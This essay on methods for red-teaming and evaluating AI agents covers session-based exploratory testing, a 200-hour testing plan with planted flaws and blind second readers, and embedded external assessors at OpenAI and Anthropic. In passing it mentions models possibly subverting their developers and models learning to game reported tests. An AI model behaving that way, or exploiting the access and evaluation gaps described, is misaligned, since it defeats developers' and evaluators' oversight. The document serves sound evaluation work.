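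### Testing in sessions

People who test without a script often find it hard to say afterwards what they covered. Jonathan Bach and his brother James ran into this problem while leading a team that tested a large product. When Jonathan asked people what they had done that day, some gave him detailed notes and others said little more than that they had tested things. Bach (2000), in *Session-Based Test Management*, describes the brothers' solution, which has four steps:

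1. Someone writes a charter, a short statement of what to test or what kind of problem to look for. For an agent, it might be "Find out whether the agent misreads long test logs".
2. A tester works on the charter for about 90 minutes without email, meetings or calls. The tester may leave the charter to follow up something else that looks important.
3. The tester fills in a session sheet with notes, problems, open questions, and a rough split of the time between testing, investigating problems and setting up.
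4. The test manager holds a short debriefing about what happened, what the tester achieved, what got in the way, what remains to be done and how the tester feels about it.

One of Bach's own sheets covers a menu in a mapping program. He listed three problems, including a request for a CD that was already in the drive. He also noted that he didn't know which details should appear at which zoom level. Notes like this are useful because they show where the tester had no way to judge whether the program's behaviour was correct.

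All the sheets have the same format, so a program can add them up by area or by tester, which helps with planning. In Bach's example, a team has time for 200 more sessions in four weeks. With 25 areas to test and two new versions of the product each week, that allows only one session per area per version.

Bach expected three sessions a day from each tester, but the sheets showed that over two months his team averaged about two and spent 61% of its working time outside sessions. A team with 200 expert hours should therefore check whether those hours include meetings and email.

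Bach invented the method he describes, and his article covers one project with no comparison group. He acknowledges the method's burdens, which fall mostly on the manager. When the team tried working without debriefings, the session sheets got worse and the figures became meaningless. Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2015), in *Test Better by Exploring*, call sessions the most commonly proposed way to manage exploratory testing, but say that hardly anyone has studied what kind of documentation supports it best.

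### How much freedom should testers have?

A charter can leave almost everything to the tester or almost nothing. Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues (2017), in *Exploratory Testing*, defined five levels of freedom and discussed them with 20 people at four companies in Sweden. Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues (2017), in *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing*, then worked out with seven testers at Ericsson how much time each level should get:

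| Level of freedom | What the tester receives | Recommended share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle | Only the product | 16% |
| High | One or more general goals | 18% |
| Medium | Goals and some limits, such as risks to focus on | 23% |
| Low | Also the steps to follow | 22% |
| Scripted | Also the data to enter | 21% |

The focus groups expected freer testing to find more serious and more unexpected defects, to need less preparation, and to keep testers motivated. One participant said the team found new defects whenever new people joined. But they also thought it made it harder to trace what the team had covered, to reproduce a defect, and to check that a product met legal requirements. One said that developers want very detailed steps for reproducing a problem, and that testers who concentrate on recording those steps stop exploring.

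The medium level looks like a good compromise, since the Ericsson testers rated it highest both for tracing coverage and for finding unknown defects. But these ratings are opinions from participants who had not used all five levels in their own work, and whom the companies had chosen partly for their interest in exploratory testing.

The recommended percentages deserve less weight. The testers divided 100 points among 17 criteria, such as how easy it is to reproduce a defect, and rated each level from 1 to 3 on every criterion. If criterion $c$ has weight $w_c$ and level $l$ has rating $r_{cl}$, the level's share of the time is

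$$s_l=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,r_{cl}}{\sum_k\sum_c w_c\,r_{ck}}.$$

Because the lowest rating is 1 instead of 0, a level rated worst on everything still gets at least 1/13 of the time (8%), and one rated best on everything gets at most 3/7 (43%). The formula therefore tends to produce a fairly even split whatever the testers think. Ghazi and colleagues intend the result as a starting point for discussion and did not test whether following it would reveal more defects.

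Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius call a person who follows a test script a bad compromise, because a program would be faster and more reliable, and a tester working without one would learn more. This seems right for testing agents too, since a program can start the same task a hundred times. Experts therefore do not follow scripts in the plan below.

### A plan for 200 hours

Suppose four testers and a lead each have 40 hours to find flaws in one agent. They could divide the time as follows. "Tested on AI" means that an experiment with AI models supports the choice, though none of these experiments used agents.

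| Work | Hours | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The lead writes charters, plants flaws and prepares a resettable environment | 18 | Lists of areas: tested on AI. Planted flaws as a measure: tested in another field |
| Testers learn how the agent works and what its users need | 6 | Only reasonable |
| All four testers separately read the same 20 saved runs | 36 | Several readers: tested in another field. No discussion beforehand: only reasonable |
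| Testers separately probe 18 areas, six of which get two testers | 36 | Second tester: tested in another field |
| Testers explore freely | 24 | Tested in another field |
| Daily debriefings and one joint meeting | 17 | Only reasonable |
| Testers try to refute 12 hypotheses | 36 | Only reasonable |
| A second reader examines eight serious findings | 12 | Only reasonable |
| The lead merges reports, logs the gaps and writes up the results | 15 | Only reasonable |

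This gives each tester 25 sessions of 90 minutes, or nine working days at three sessions a day and 13 at two. The 90-minute limit is reasonable but may not be necessary, since experts in the English breast-screening study worked for longer than that without finding fewer cancers. Short sessions do make it easier for testers to report what they did while they still remember it.

The testers all start by reading the same 20 runs. This takes each of them nine hours at 27 minutes per run, the average in Zhang and colleagues' study. The lead plants flaws in six of the runs and so doesn't take part in the search. Because the testers all read the same runs, the lead can use the overlap between their findings, along with the planted flaws, to estimate how many flaws they miss.

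Testers should not discuss their findings until all four have handed in their lists. Otherwise the overlap between their lists will be too large, and someone may talk a colleague out of a correct finding. The early debriefings therefore need more care than Bach's. The lead can ask what got in a tester's way, but must not mention what the others found or hint at the planted flaws.

The plan uses second testers only in the six areas where a missed flaw would do the most harm, because putting two testers in every area would waste time. In Wood and colleagues' experiment, the detection rates were 56.5% of defects for one tester and 72.1% for two using the same method. If those rates hold for a single session per person, and every area has the same number of flaws, 24 sessions spread over 24 areas would find as many flaws as 13.6 areas contain (24 × 0.565). Two testers in each of 12 areas would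 find only as many as 8.7 areas contain (12 × 0.721).

The charters for these areas should give the medium level of freedom, stating a goal and the main risks. In the free sessions, testers receive only the agent. These sessions take a quarter of the 96 hours of searching, which is a judgement, since no experiment shows the right share. In Itkonen and colleagues' field study, a fifth of the failures lay outside the feature the tester had set out to test, so free exploration should have time set aside for it.

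After the joint meeting, the team tries to refute its own hypotheses. The person who proposed a hypothesis writes down a rival explanation, a case in which the two predict different results, and the result that would make them give up the hypothesis. Another tester then runs the case. In the invented example, the hypothesis might be that warnings confuse the coding agent, and the rival explanation that the agent misreads any long log. Testing it on a short log full of warnings and a long log without any would help to distinguish the two explanations. Two sessions per hypothesis should usually be enough, because the agent can run many times while the testers do something else.

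For serious findings, a second reader receives the transcript without the first reader's diagnosis and decides what went wrong and how much it matters before the two compare notes. Usability professionals often rated the same problem critical in one report and minor in another, so the lead should send the second reader any finding that even one tester considers serious.

Throughout the exercise, the lead keeps a log of what nobody examined, including areas without a session, hypotheses that nobody had time to test, and access that the developer refused. Without this log, someone who sees no flaws listed for an area can't tell whether testers found none or never looked.

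### If flaws are rare or testers are scarce

The plan works poorly for a flaw that appears in one run in 1,000. The chance that 20 random runs include it is 2%. Even if the testers spent all 96 hours of searching on reading different runs, they would read about 213, and the chance would be 19%.

In that case, an AI reader should read the runs first. Suppose it screens 10,000 runs, ten of which have the flaw, and flags eight of those ten and 1% of the sound ones. The testers then have about 108 runs to check, which takes 49 hours if one person reads each. The hours for shared reading, plus half of those for free exploration, would almost cover this. The team would no longer have overlap between human readers, so the lead should hide known flawed runs among the 10,000 before the AI reader starts. The hidden runs must also be rare, because people search differently when they expect to find flaws.

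A team of two experts with 40 hours each should reserve time for the work that needs a second person. Of their 80 hours, they could spend ten on preparation, 18 on separately reading the same 20 runs, 18 on probing 12 areas once each, and six on free exploration. The other 28 could go to five hypotheses (15 hours), a second reading of four serious findings (six), and the log and report (seven). Someone outside the team would have to plant the flaws. A lone tester can't provide these independent checks, and would do better to use a few hours of a colleague's time for second reading than for more searching.

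### The same sequence for interpretability

A team that can examine the model's internal activity needs similar protection against its own ideas. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators build their assessments around a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Apollo Research is an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers. Researchers could treat the name of a feature as a claim of the same kind, and divide the work so that whoever proposed the name doesn't test it:

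1. The proposer writes down the name and the predictions that follow from it.
2. A second researcher chooses new steps, and a third person, who has seen only the written name, predicts where the feature is active. The proposer may know things about the feature that its name doesn't convey.
3. The second researcher reruns the agent with the feature or a random direction suppressed, and someone who doesn't know which runs are which counts how often the behaviour occurs.
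4. The team compares the results with the written predictions and keeps, narrows or drops the name.

Bolukbasi and colleagues have already used blind readers and random controls on a language model. The rest of the procedure seems reasonable but lacks that precedent. Eight sessions, or 12 hours in total, would probably be enough for two such hypotheses, and the team can take that time from the 36 hours it has for refutation. In AuditBench, tools that read or changed a model's internal activity often failed to help an AI investigator, which is a reason not to give such tools more time at first.

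### What laboratories and evaluators do

In 2025, outside experts mostly tested models that a developer was about to release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that assessors of its o3 model had received both early versions and launch candidates. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended and says that outside teams apply their own methods.

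Letting testers choose their methods doesn't help if the flaw arises where they have no access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some evaluators had already begun to examine companies' internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment that covered one month.

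In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic promised a team from METR "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

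OpenAI and each assessor agree on a subject, and the assessor has some freedom within it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and sets its own priorities within it, which is close to free exploration under a broad charter. Apollo Research tests four claims. One is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. This testing resembles the attempts at refutation in the 200-hour plan. Goodfire works on interpretability, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

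Transluce reviews the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Because the four organisations examine largely different subjects, they can cover more between them, but their findings will overlap too little for anyone to estimate how much they missed.

The assessors have more time than the plan assumes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is more than 4,000 hours, about 20 times what the plan assumes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, with a fuller assessment to follow in early 2027.

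Companies still control much of what assessors may publish. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but less justified for a finding that is merely embarrassing.

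Anthropic's terms for reviewers have become less restrictive. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to rely entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto, but it can remove material in predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

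The first results under closer access show that reviewers can publish disagreements with the company, but not always their most informative evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they can't check it.

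Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls well short of the employee-like access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the subjects are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that nobody can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

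This criticism is credible because METR's investigators learned at OpenAI how much a first selection of transcripts can leave out. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions, and Apollo Research will list questions it could not assess. Both practices serve the same purpose as the plan's log of gaps. They take little effort, and any evaluator could adopt them.

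### Fixed tests or free exploration?

When testers explore freely, their results are hard to compare. If one team probes an agent and another later probes its successor, a longer list of flaws may only mean that the second team was better at finding them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly says in EconoTimes that inconsistent methods make assessments difficult to compare. A fixed set of tasks solves much of this problem. It also gives developers the exact steps they want for reproducing a failure, and lets them check that a repair still works in the next version.

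The main objection to a fixed test is that it covers only failures that somebody foresaw. Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius argue that software fails in too many unexpected ways for anyone to list them all in advance. Agents can do far more unexpected things than most programs. AI models can also learn the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the tests that companies report. If it has, a good score would be misleading, and repeating the test would only make people more confident in that score.

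A team should use exploration to find flaws and fixed tests to track the ones it has found. Participants in Ghazi and colleagues' focus groups suggested this order for ordinary software, testing freely early on and using scripts for later versions. In the 200-hour plan, the lead would turn each confirmed flaw into a task that a program can run and score. The developer should keep some of these tasks out of training and replace them from time to time.

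Fixed tests need many runs because an agent's behaviour varies. If an old version fails 5 of 100 runs and a new one fails 10, the difference could easily be due to chance. Tests should also use the whole agent because, as Solaiman points out, a better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. If a team changes the harness between versions, it can't attribute a change in score to the model.
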